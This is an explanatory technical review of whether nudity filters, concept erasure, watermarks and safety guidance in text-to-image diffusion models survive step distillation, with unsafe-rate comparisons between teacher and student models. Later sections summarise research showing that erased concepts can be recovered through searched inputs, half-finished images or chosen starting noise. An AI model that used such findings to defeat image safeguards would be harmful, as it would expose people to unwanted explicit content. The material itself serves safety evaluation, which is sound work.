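# Whether safety filters, watermarks and concept removals survive diffusion step distillation

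## How few-step image generators are made and where protections sit

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, start with random noise and clean it up in steps into a picture that fits a written prompt. The standard versions are slow because they need a few dozen steps, each a pass through a neural network with billions of parameters. In *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) at about 15 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre chip with 32 steps. The Turbo version, which uses four steps, took just under one second.

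Turbo is a separate set of weights made by step distillation. Its makers trained a few-step model, the student, to produce in one to eight steps what the slow model, the teacher, produces in dozens.

Developers and academics have added several kinds of protection to image generators. They edit a model's weights to stop it drawing nudity or a particular artist's style (concept erasure), steer the generator away from unsafe content while it runs, and hide watermarks in its pictures so that software can recognise them later. They designed most of these protections for the many-step teacher. Whether a protection survives distillation depends first on which part of the generator contains it.

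### From noise to picture

A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A random number generator fills a small grid of numbers, called a latent, with noise. The latent is a compressed form of a picture, and processing it takes much less computation than processing pixels. The denoiser takes the noisy latent, the current noise level and the encoded prompt, and predicts how to make the latent cleaner. The sampler, a short program with no learned weights, sets the sequence of noise levels and uses each prediction to update the latent. Once the noise is gone, an image decoder expands the latent into pixels.

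FLUX and SD3.5 are both flow-matching models, which have an especially simple recipe for noise. In training, the latent x₀ of a real image and a draw of pure noise x₁ give a mixture

z = (1 − σ)x₀ + σx₁

where σ is the noise level, 1 for pure noise and 0 for a clean image. As σ rises, z travels in a straight line in the direction x₁ − x₀. The denoiser learns to predict that direction, called the velocity v, from z alone. At generation time there is no x₀ yet, so the sampler starts at σ = 1 and moves against the predicted velocity, towards the image:

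z_new = z − (σ − σ_new) · v

The formula allows a single step from σ = 1 to σ = 0, but *One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* (Frans, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails. Training pairs images with noise at random, so many different images could lie behind the same noisy latent, and the best available prediction is an average over all of them. At σ = 1 the latent carries no information about any picture, so the prediction points to the mean of the training images. One full-length step therefore produces a blur, even if training went perfectly. With small steps, each move resolves some of the ambiguity before the next prediction. A few-step student therefore needs a different training target from its teacher's, rather than more training of the same sort.

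### Guidance, external and baked in

Without guidance, a denoiser follows prompts loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

v_guided = v(∅) + ω(v(c) − v(∅))

If one entry of the velocity is 1.0 for the empty prompt and 1.2 for the real prompt, and the guidance scale ω is 3.5, the sampler uses 1.0 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.7. At ω = 1 the formula reduces to v(c), which means no guidance. Some papers define the scale differently. *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (Meng, Rombach and colleagues, 2022) uses 0 for no guidance, so its strength of 2.5 is an ω of 3.5.

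When c names something unwanted, such as "nudity", the difference v(c) − v(∅) is the concept direction. Many protections depend on this direction. Erasure methods train a model to move away from it, and safety guidance subtracts something like it at each step.

Guidance requires a second pass at each step, which distillation can remove without changing the number of steps. Meng and colleagues first trained a student, starting from the teacher's weights, to reproduce the combined result of both passes in one, with the guidance strength as an extra input. They then reduced the number of steps. On small ImageNet pictures, the final model needed 4 to 16 steps to match a teacher that used 1,024 steps of two passes each.

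FLUX Dev has been through guidance distillation only. As Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, describe it, Black Forest Labs distilled it from the closed model FLUX Pro. It takes the guidance scale as an input and makes one pass per step, but it still runs for 50 steps by default. It is a distilled model and it is not a few-step model, which is an easy thing to get wrong when reading model names. These are the five models that Ziv and Sharif compared, at the settings they used:

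| Model | Steps | Guidance | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | External, two passes per step | Many-step teacher |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | One pass, scale is an input | Guidance-distilled from FLUX Pro |
| SD3.5 Turbo | 4 | Baked in | Adversarial student of SD3.5 Large |
| FLUX Schnell | 4 | Baked in | Adversarial student, teacher undisclosed |
| FLUX SCFM | 4 | One pass, scale is an input | Shortcut student of FLUX Dev, trained by Ziv and Sharif |

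"Baked in" means that the student learned from guided outputs and now reproduces the effect of guidance in a single pass, with no scale to adjust. In the example above, such a student returns roughly 1.7 for the prompt. Its output for the empty prompt is less predictable because, as Ziv and Sharif point out, training never targets that output directly and changes it only through the shared weights. If that output stayed at 1.0, the concept direction would be 0.7, compared with 0.2 in the teacher. Nobody outside the companies can correct for this exactly, because the ω used to train SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell is not public.

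A few-step model need not have guidance baked in. The four-step student that Cai and colleagues distilled from SD3.5 Large took 1.81 seconds per image, nearly twice Turbo's 0.94, probably because it still makes both guidance passes while Turbo makes one.

In the popular recipes, though, guidance seems to be central. *Decoupled DMD* (2025), a study of the distribution-matching method described below, splits the training signal into a part that comes from guidance and a part that matches the student's images to the teacher's. It identifies the guidance part as the main reason the model can be converted to few steps, and the matching part as a regulariser, which keeps training stable. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear why guidance has this effect.

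### What the student is trained to match

Surveys classify the methods differently. *Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups progressive distillation with methods that follow the teacher's path, while Cai and colleagues group it with methods that compare outputs. Whether protections survive depends less on this classification than on where each method's target comes from and which weights the student starts with.

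Progressive distillation is the oldest of the main families. Salimans and Ho (2022), in *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models*, start the student as an exact copy of the teacher. They add noise to a real training image, let the teacher take two steps from there, and train the student to reach the same result in one. The trained student then becomes the teacher for the next round, which halves the number of steps again. Salimans and Ho began with samplers of up to 8,192 steps and ended with 4. Real images supply only the starting points, and the teacher alone determines the target. That target is sharp because the teacher's two steps lead from a given noisy latent to a single result, whereas many clean images could have produced that latent.

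In consistency distillation, the student learns to jump from any point on the teacher's path straight to its end. Training again starts by adding noise to a real image, and the teacher moves the result one small step towards clean. The student then predicts the finished image from the noisier point and is trained to match a prediction made from the cleaner point by a slowly updated average of its own weights. *Consistency Models* (2023) reports that using this average greatly stabilised training. The student normally starts with the teacher's weights. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for distillation generally, this takes far less compute than training from scratch.

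Shortcut training similarly requires one long step to give the same result as two steps of half the length. Frans and colleagues applied this requirement during a model's original training, so the model had no teacher and inherited no weights. The network took the step size as an input. It learned from real images at the smallest step size and from pairs of its own shorter steps at larger ones. This took about 16% more computing than training an ordinary model.

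Existing models have no input for step size. Cai and colleagues' method, SCFM, therefore trains the student to make its paths nearly straight, so that step size matters little. The frozen teacher supplies the two short steps for part of each training batch, and an averaged copy of the student supplies them for the rest. The target is the mean of their velocities, weighted by step length. The method could turn FLUX Dev into a three-step model in less than a day on one A100.

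Unusually, SCFM also freezes the starting weights and trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional weights whose effect is added to that of the originals. Any earlier edit to the original weights would therefore remain in the file, but it might no longer work with the adapter applied.

Adversarial distillation trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the student's pictures from a reference set, while training the student to make pictures that the discriminator misclassifies. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, usually called ADD, that uses real images as the reference set. ADD also adds noise to the student's picture, uses a frozen teacher to remove it, and trains the student towards the cleaned version. The student starts from pretrained weights and runs without external guidance.

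Their ablations show that the student's realism came from its pretrained weights and the real images, while the teacher slightly improved the match between picture and prompt. They scored students by FID, a distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. The full method scored 20.6, and removing the teacher's target raised the score only to 20.8. Students failed when trained on the teacher's target alone (315.6) or started from random weights (293.6). FID does not measure safety, but if someone had erased a concept from the teacher and the real images included it, there would be reason to expect the student to relearn it from those images.

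The successor method, LADD, trains without real images. In *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024) had the teacher generate the reference set at a constant guidance scale, and had the discriminator work on the teacher's internal features. Students trained on these synthetic latents followed prompts substantially better than students trained on real ones, and the separate teacher target no longer helped. A LADD student therefore learns from its teacher's generated images, including the effects of guidance. Training stays in latent space and never uses the image decoder.

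Distribution matching trains the student so that its images, taken together, resemble the teacher's. The student need not turn a given piece of noise into the same image the teacher would. In *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023) start the student from the teacher's weights and add noise to each image it makes. The frozen teacher and a second denoiser, trained continually on the student's output, then each remove the noise. The difference between their outputs shows how to change the student's images to look more like the teacher's and less like its own. To keep the student from leaving out whole kinds of image, Yin and colleagues also trained it on stored pairs of starting noise and finished teacher image. Their one-step model took 90 milliseconds per image, compared with 2,590 for Stable Diffusion. A follow-up, *Improved Distribution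 Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), dropped the stored pairs and added a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones.

Except for shortcut models trained from scratch, a student usually starts with its teacher's weights, so a concept erased from the teacher has some chance of staying erased. The methods differ in how they then train the student. ADD and the improved form of distribution matching are the ones in which outside images can teach the student to generate things the teacher does not.

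### Where each protection sits

The table follows the generator from prompt to picture.

| Part of the generator | Protection found there | Does step distillation change this part? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, before the text encoder | Check that blocks unsafe requests | No |
| Starting noise | Watermark pattern in the noise | No, but reading the mark may require the denoiser |
| Denoiser | Erased concept, or a watermark learned from marked training images | Yes |
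| Sampler | Safety guidance and negative prompts | Yes: fewer steps, often no second pass |
| Image decoder | Watermark that the decoder adds to every picture | No |
| Finished picture | Check that blocks unsafe images | No |

Step distillation therefore changes the denoiser and the sampler and leaves the other parts alone. The weights of those other parts stay the same almost by construction, because training does not update them. ADD passes images through the decoder to compute its score, but it trains only the student and the discriminator. SCFM trains an adapter inside the denoiser. A company may choose to release a student with a new decoder or without its filter, but distillation does not require either change.

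The rule is much less reliable as a prediction about protections, and it could be wrong in either direction. A protection outside the denoiser may still depend on it. For example, some watermarks are placed in the starting noise, and a detector reads them by running the generator backwards from the picture to estimate that noise. This process, called inversion, uses the denoiser, which distillation has replaced. A filter on finished pictures has a milder version of the same problem if few-step pictures look different from the ones its designers tested.

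A protection inside the teacher's denoiser might pass to the student, because the student starts from the teacher's weights and learns to imitate its outputs.

Protections that act in the sampler look most likely to be lost. SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell run without the second pass that guidance needs, and even if someone restores it, guidance has few steps in which to act. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked how closely intermediate images resembled the final one in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The teacher's images approached the final one gradually over many steps, while the few-step model's image was largely settled within a few.

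### Three meanings of "survive"

Claims that a protection does or does not survive distillation often talk past each other, because the word covers three different things.

Inheritance means the student has the protection without further work. For example, if someone erases nudity from a teacher and someone else distils that teacher, the student does not generate nudity either. Reapplication means someone can install the protection on the student after distillation. Equal strength means the protection works as well on the student as on the teacher, whether it was inherited or reapplied.

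Whether a distilled student inherits a protection and whether someone can add that protection later often have different answers. A filter on finished pictures is never inherited, since it is separate software, but anyone can attach it to any generator. A negative prompt, which names what the picture should not contain, normally replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so a student that runs without that formula has no place for it. Concept erasure can be applied to any model with open weights, but how strong it is remains an open question.

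Whether a protection is equally strong in the teacher and the student depends on how strength is measured. Suppose it cuts the share of unsafe images from 20% to 5% in the teacher and from 30% to 7.5% in the student. It removes three quarters of them in both cases, so by that measure it is equally strong. But the protected student still produces unsafe images 1.5 times as often as the protected teacher, and the remaining rate is what matters to whoever deploys the student. Evaluations should report both the relative reduction and the remaining rate.

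### How experiments measure it

An unsafe rate is the share of generated images that an automatic detector flags. Ziv and Sharif use two detectors for nudity. NudeNet is an image-recognition network that draws boxes around body parts and gives each box a confidence score. An image counts as unsafe if at least one box marks exposed buttocks, anus, female breasts, or male or female genitals with a confidence of 0.2 or more. SD-Checker, which shipped with early releases of Stable Diffusion, converts the whole image into a vector using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. It flags the image if this vector is too close to any of a fixed list of unsafe concepts.

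On the unprotected models in Ziv and Sharif's tests, SD-Checker flagged more than twice as many images as NudeNet, so a rate means little unless the detector is named. It also means little without the prompts. Ziv and Sharif used NSFW-1k, their set of 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a sexually explicit collection, so their rates describe people who are trying to get such images. They used Q16, another CLIP-based detector, for violence, and no human graded the images.

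A person who wants an unsafe image can run the same prompt again. To account for this, the "any of five seeds" metrics, written NudeNet@5 and SD-Checker@5, use five images per prompt, each generated from different starting noise, and count the prompt as unsafe if the detector flags any of them. If each image had an independent 25% chance of being flagged, 76% of prompts would count as unsafe. Measured figures are well below those expected under independence because some prompts repeatedly yield unsafe images and others almost never do.

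A model that produces only unrecognizable images has an unsafe rate of zero, so experiments also report picture quality. Ziv and Sharif mainly use HPSv2, a scoring model trained on human preferences between images. In their tests, unprotected models at default settings score between 0.278 and 0.294, so a drop of 0.01 is substantial.

Watermark tests commonly use two other measures. Many watermarks carry a hidden message, and bit accuracy is the share of its bits that a decoder recovers correctly. Random guessing gets about half the bits right, so 50% accuracy means the watermark is gone. The second measure is the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of marked images a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images.

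Bit accuracy and detection rate can give quite different impressions of the same watermark. If a watermark carries a 48-bit message, and each bit matches in an unmarked image with an independent 50% probability, a detector that requires at least 33 matching bits raises a false alarm on about 0.7% of unmarked images. A damaged watermark with a bit accuracy of only 75% would still pass that threshold in nearly nine images out of ten, if the errors are independent. A 1% false-alarm rate is also generous, since a platform that scans a million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly label 10,000 of them.

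## How much unsafe content few-step models produce without added protection

A student can be less safe than its teacher even when neither has added protection. To judge whether a protection works on a few-step model, one first needs to know how often the model and its teacher produce unsafe images without it. The most direct evidence comes from Ziv and Sharif, who ran students and teachers on the same explicit prompts and scored the images with the same detectors.

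### Students and their teachers

The comparison requires pairs in which the teacher is known, such as SD3.5 Large and SD3.5 Turbo. The FLUX family had no such pair, so Ziv and Sharif trained FLUX SCFM, using the shortcut method because they lacked the resources to run adversarial distillation. They ran each model at its default number of steps and generated five images for each of the 1,000 prompts in NSFW-1k.

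They chose these prompts because I2P, the usual benchmark of inappropriate prompts, turned out to be fairly mild. On I2P, NudeNet flagged 4.5% of Turbo's images and 6.3% of FLUX SCFM's. On NSFW-1k the rates are several times higher:

| Share flagged as unsafe | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, all images | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
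| NudeNet, any of five seeds | 52.4% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 63.9% |
| SD-Checker, all images | 54.2% | 66.5% | 61.1% | 70.7% |
| SD-Checker, any of five seeds | 81.5% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 90.2% |

The student is worse in all eight comparisons. The unsafe rate measured by NudeNet rises by 8.0 percentage points (a 33% relative increase) in the SD3.5 pair and by 7.2 points (28%) in the FLUX pair. With 5,000 images per model, the standard error of each difference is about 0.9 points, so chance does not plausibly explain either gap.

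The gap between the students and their teachers is smaller when a user makes five attempts per prompt, with the relative increase in the NudeNet rate falling to 12% for SD3.5 and 15% for FLUX. The students' unsafe images are more concentrated on particular prompts. Among prompts that gave at least one flagged image, an average of 2.8 out of five images were flagged for Turbo and 2.3 for its teacher. So part of the increase probably comes from prompts for which the teacher would also have produced an unsafe image after a few tries.

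Ziv and Sharif also scored how unsafe each image was, using its highest similarity to any concept on SD-Checker's list. Turbo's scores were higher overall, and the difference was largest at the top of the scale, where Turbo produced 77% of the images that scored above 0.25. If both models contributed the same number of images, Turbo's scored above 0.25 more than three times as often as SD3.5 Large's. However, the score measures closeness to a concept in CLIP's representation, and nobody has calibrated it against human judgements of how explicit a picture is.

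### Fewer steps with the same weights

A student differs from its teacher both in its weights and in its number of steps. To look at the steps alone, Ziv and Sharif kept the weights fixed and ran the two teachers at 16 steps, which is few for these models but still gives coherent pictures. They did the same with two versions from which they had erased nudity, using the erasure methods ESD and EraseAnything. The figures are percentages of images, or of prompts in the five-seed columns:

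| Model | Steps | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 → 16 | 24.3 → 24.9 | 52.4 → 53.9 | 54.2 → 55.7 | 81.5 → 83.7 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 → 16 | 25.6 → 28.1 | 55.7 → 58.9 | 61.1 → 61.2 | 85.7 → 84.2 |
| SD3.5 Large, erased with ESD | 28 → 16 | 8.2 → 8.6 | 26.5 → 28.5 | 38.9 → 40.7 | 71.9 → 71.4 |
| FLUX Dev, erased with EraseAnything | 50 → 16 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 25.5 → 30.8 | 45.5 → 48.6 | 76.3 → 78.2 |

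Fourteen of the sixteen figures go up and two go down, but most of the changes are small. The NudeNet increase for unprotected SD3.5 Large is 30 extra images out of 5,000, which could easily be chance. The increase for FLUX Dev is 123 images, which is less likely to be chance. Ziv and Sharif report an average rise of about 10% in the NudeNet rate, but the individual rises range from 2% and 5% for the two SD3.5 models to 10% for FLUX Dev and 23% for its erased version. FLUX Dev also had the larger cut in steps, which may explain the difference between the model families.

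The erased FLUX Dev result matters most in practice because whoever runs an open model chooses the number of steps. A safety test at 50 steps would understate how often this model produces nudity at 16 steps.

A second experiment covered a wider range of step counts with a single prompt, "A photo of a gorgeous woman, erotic". Ziv and Sharif generated 200 images at each setting, reusing the same starting noise, and measured the images' CLIP similarity to the word "nudity". Similarity rose as steps fell, in both teachers and students. For FLUX Dev it rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at 8, and for Turbo from 0.231 at 8 steps to 0.248 at 1. The shared noise makes this a cleaner comparison than the larger test, but it uses only one prompt, and image quality drops at the lowest step counts, which may also affect the similarity score.

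Step count alone does not seem to explain the gap between students and teachers. Running the teacher at 16 steps reproduces less than a tenth of the NudeNet gap for SD3.5 and about a third for FLUX. Running it at four steps might reproduce more, but the teacher makes poor images at that setting, so the comparison would be hard to interpret.

### Results that do not fit

The violence results are much less uniform. Ziv and Sharif took violent prompts from the T2I-RiskyPrompt collection and scored the images with the Q16 detector. Using fewer steps again raised the teachers' unsafe rates slightly, from 62.3% to 64.2% for SD3.5 Large and from 54.6% to 55.5% for FLUX Dev, although FLUX Dev's five-seed rate fell from 76.9% to 76.4%.

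On violence, FLUX SCFM was less safe than its teacher, FLUX Dev (59.7% against 54.6%), but SD3.5 Turbo was safer than its teacher, SD3.5 Large (56.4% against 62.3%). Turbo was also safer on the five-seed measure. The paper does not discuss this reversal, which is nearly as large as the nudity gap in the other direction. Its general claim that few-step models are often less safe than their teachers therefore holds for nudity in both pairs, but for violence only in FLUX.

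Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same SD3.5 pair in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, which compares diffusion models with multimodal language models. They turned off external safety mechanisms and used a different classifier, the Moderation API, to label ten images per prompt. On long, descriptive prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, the average unsafe share was 28% for SD3.5 Large and 20% for Turbo, the distilled student. These prompts were rewrites of only 30 originals, so a few of them could have produced the difference.

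FLUX Schnell is another apparent exception. NudeNet flagged 23.5% of its images, compared with 25.6% for FLUX Dev, and Schnell was also lower on the other three nudity measures. Ziv and Sharif reasonably leave it out of their main comparison because FLUX Dev may not be its teacher. If the real teacher had an unsafe rate of 20%, for example, distillation made Schnell less safe, so Schnell can't count for or against the finding unless its teacher is known.

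Schnell shows that a four-step model need not have a high unsafe rate. Schnell and FLUX SCFM both use four steps, yet their NudeNet rates differ by 9.3 points, more than either gap between student and teacher. Someone choosing among released models learns more from testing each one than from its step count.

Patel and colleagues report mixed evidence from older versions of Stable Diffusion. They motivate their work on unlearning (another name for concept erasure) with a distilled model that had more unsafe detections than its base model before any unlearning, and they write that distillation can amplify unwanted concepts. But when they distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 themselves, using a latent-space form of consistency distillation, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images from I2P prompts barely changed, from 291 for the base model to 290 for the student. Counts for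 the individual categories also barely changed. Exposed female breasts, by far the most common category, went from 252 to 253.

This second result deserves more weight than the first, because the team that reported the counts also made the student, from a known teacher. It differs from the tests on SD3.5 and FLUX in the age of the model, the distillation method and the mildness of the prompts. Any of these differences might explain why the rate did not rise. On the same prompts, Patel and colleagues counted 744 detections for a few-step version of DreamShaper, a customised Stable Diffusion model, so the choice of base model can evidently matter far more than distillation.

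### What might explain the gap

Guidance is a serious confounder in the comparison between the two FLUX models. Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX Dev at a guidance scale of 3.5 and FLUX SCFM, the student, at 5, the recommended setting for each. A higher scale exaggerates what the prompt describes, and these prompts describe explicit images. The student may therefore have produced more nudity because it followed the prompts more closely. Their later measurements make this more likely. At equal guidance, the concept direction for nudity is about the same length in both models, but at the settings used here it is 1.4 times as long in the student.

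Running FLUX Dev at a guidance scale of 5 as well would show how much of the gap remains, but the paper does not report that test. The comparison is harder for SD3.5 because the strength of the guidance built into Turbo is not public, though one could run SD3.5 Large at several scales and check whether any reproduces Turbo's unsafe rate. These tests would help show whether the gap comes from using few steps or from strong guidance, which a developer could reduce when training the next student. The results would not change what a user gets at the default settings.

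The Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is compatible with this explanation, though one pair of models is too little to establish a pattern. The student matched ordinary prompts slightly less well than its base model, with a CLIP score of 0.302 against 0.317, and it did not produce more nudity.

Unsafe training images are another possible cause. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same flow-matching model several times on about eight million images, changing the share of unsafe ones each time. They ran each version on 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them adversarial. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training images to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe and 26.4% when 9.6% were. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each version's outputs were unsafe.

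Unsafe images in the distillation data are unlikely to explain the FLUX SCFM result. Ziv and Sharif distilled the model on LAION-Pop, a public collection of high-resolution pictures, after removing every image with an automatic "not safe for work" score of 0.2 or more. Shortcut training also does not take its targets from real images. Unsafe images could still explain the Turbo result, because Stability AI used adversarial distillation, which can draw on real images, and the LAION-Pop filtering did not apply to its data.

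Further training can make a model less safe even when all the new images are safe. Friedrich and colleagues took the model trained without any flagged images and fine-tuned it on a small set of entirely safe photographs, and its unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points. The same could have happened to FLUX SCFM, although their experiment used ordinary fine-tuning of a many-step model, and distillation with a frozen teacher might behave differently.

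Part of the gap could also come from the detectors. A clearer or more conventional picture of a scene might cross NudeNet's confidence threshold when a muddled picture of the same scene would not. Leng and colleagues found an extreme case with 50 convoluted prompts from the forum 4chan. SD3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as garbled pixels or pictures of text, 80% of the time, and Turbo did so 66% of the time. Across all the models they tested, the classifier labeled 99.4% of the damaged images as safe. On prompts like these, Turbo produces an undamaged image 1.7 times as often as its teacher, and its measured unsafe rate could be higher for that reason alone.

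There are two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole nudity gap. The students were less safe according to both NudeNet and SD-Checker, which work quite differently. The students' images were also no better in general. On harmless prompts, Turbo's HPSv2 score was 0.287 against 0.291 for its teacher, and FLUX SCFM's was 0.278 against 0.294. But scores on harmless prompts are weak evidence of how well a model draws explicit scenes. A blind comparison of both models' images by human raters could settle the question, but Ziv and Sharif did not attempt one because it would have required people to look at large amounts of explicit material.

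## What concept erasure leaves in a model

Concept erasure works inside the denoiser, the part of the generator that step distillation retrains. In Ziv and Sharif's tests, it cut the share of images that NudeNet flagged by about two thirds in both teachers. That figure measures responses to explicit prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models have lost the ability to draw nudity or only respond differently when asked for it. A model that still has the ability might start using it again after the large amount of further training that step distillation involves.

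### Three ways to erase a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. It starts with two copies of the denoiser, freezes one, and trains the other to match a target computed from the frozen copy. In the notation used above for guidance, the loss is

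‖ v_new(c) − [ v_old(∅) − η( v_old(c) − v_old(∅) ) ] ‖²

The original paper uses predicted noise instead of velocity, but the formula has the same form. The first term, v_new(c), is the trained copy's prediction when the prompt names the concept. The target, in brackets, is v_old(∅), the frozen copy's prediction for an empty prompt, minus the concept direction multiplied by a strength η. At η = 0, the model would learn to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. With the default η = 1, it learns to shift its prediction as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the name originally did, but in the opposite direction.

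In the earlier example, the model predicts 1.0 for the empty prompt and 1.2 for the concept, so the target is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the empty-prompt output stays at 1.0, guidance at a scale of 3.5 gives 1.0 + 3.5 × (0.8 − 1.0) = 0.3, compared with 1.7 before erasure. Guidance then pushes the picture away from the concept instead of towards it.

ESD trains a copy of the model on partly denoised latents, which the copy produces by starting to generate an image of the concept and stopping partway. Training takes 1,000 updates, each on one latent. *CRCE* (2025) classes ESD as self-distillation because a frozen copy of the model supervises the new one. Step distillation also uses a frozen model to supervise a new one, but with a different training target.

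ESD's loss applies only when the prompt names the concept. How far the effect spreads to other prompts depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser, and ESD-u trains the other layers. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x left other artists' styles mostly unchanged, while ESD-u also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from those artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for erasing nudity, which can appear in a picture even if the prompt does not mention it.

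Unified concept editing (UCE) replaces training with a calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns the encoded words into keys, which determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the other turns them into values, which determine what the word contributes there. The new version of each matrix W minimises

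Σ_erase ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ_keep ‖W c − W_old c‖²

The first sum makes the new matrix give each erased concept c the output that the old matrix gave a substitute c*, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. The second sum keeps the output for a list of other concepts unchanged. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute. Erasing 100 artists barely changed the model's FID (15.09, against 14.49 for the original), but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40. UCE doesn't change any layers outside cross-attention.

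Neither method transfers easily to FLUX, which processes text and image together and has no separate cross-attention layers. Its text encoder, T5, is also bad at matching single words to related ones. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that T5's closest matches for "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl", so T5 is little help in choosing which related words to erase and which to protect.

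*EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for these newer models, which Fan and colleagues later extended. Both versions train a LoRA adapter. In the extended version, the erasure loss combines ESD's loss with a penalty on attention to the concept's words. Shuffling the words of the training prompts stops the adapter from memorising where the concept appears in them. A further loss keeps predictions for unrelated concepts unchanged, and another is meant to make the network treat the concept's name like an unrelated word. The optimiser gives these two losses more weight when the network starts to get worse at generating unrelated concepts.

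### Avoidance and destruction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote that weights edited with ESD are safe to distribute because even someone with full access to them could not get around the erasure, but later experiments contradict this.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of erasure. In avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it but could still draw it. In destruction, the model becomes very unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input, and draws something close to it instead. Testing with an ordinary prompt doesn't show which has happened, because the picture lacks the concept either way.

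Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the edited models with four families of probes. They searched for inputs that bring the concept back without changing the weights. They gave the model visual context, either an image with a missing region to fill in or a half-finished image from the unedited model. They added extra noise during generation to widen the range of possible images. They also tracked what the model generated in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger.

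The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object. The third column shows the result of Textual Inversion, which searches for a new word embedding that makes the model generate the concept. For the fourth column, the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased ran the other 40.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Half-finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
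|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE (repeated UCE-style edits) | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO (trains against searched inputs) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector (learns the concept, then subtracts the change) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent (trains the model to fail on the concept) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

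All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. Under the probes, UCE and both forms of ESD behave like avoidance, while gradient ascent behaves like destruction. Task vectors and STEREO resist searched inputs but do worse on some of the visual tests, so Lu and colleagues do not treat the distinction as absolute. RECE resisted another kind of input search (7.2%) but not Textual Inversion, and it looks like avoidance on these figures.

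The erasure methods that resisted best also did the most damage to concepts that nobody wanted to erase. They may have resisted partly because they made the model draw everything worse, but general damage can't explain why the erased object fell to 0.6% while unrelated objects remained at 52%.

In the hole-filling test, the hole covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so the accuracies of 62% to 69% for every method are weak evidence of what the models retained. The extra-noise probe gave the concept many chances to appear by keeping the best of 24 images per prompt, and the object was found in 30.7% of ESD-x's images and 2.7% of gradient ascent's. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for only 200 updates, at twice the original learning rate, so a fully trained version might have resisted the probes better.

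### Starting noise for erased pictures

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise instead of prompts. They took pictures of six concepts and used inversion to estimate the noise from which a model with the concept erased would generate each picture. Across nine erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the models typically reproduced the pictures with a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels or more, which is a fairly close match.

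Rusanovsky and colleagues tested whether pictures of an erased concept require unusual starting noise. If a random number generator would never produce that noise, the model's ability to make the pictures would matter little. They compared it with the noise they recovered for ordinary photographs. On their scale, 1 means both are equally typical of random noise, and higher values mean the noise for the erased concept is less typical. A hypothetical successful erasure in the paper scores 43. The highest score for a real method was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many methods scored about the same as the unedited model. In another test, with five pictures per concept, they found at least ten quite different starting noises for each picture.

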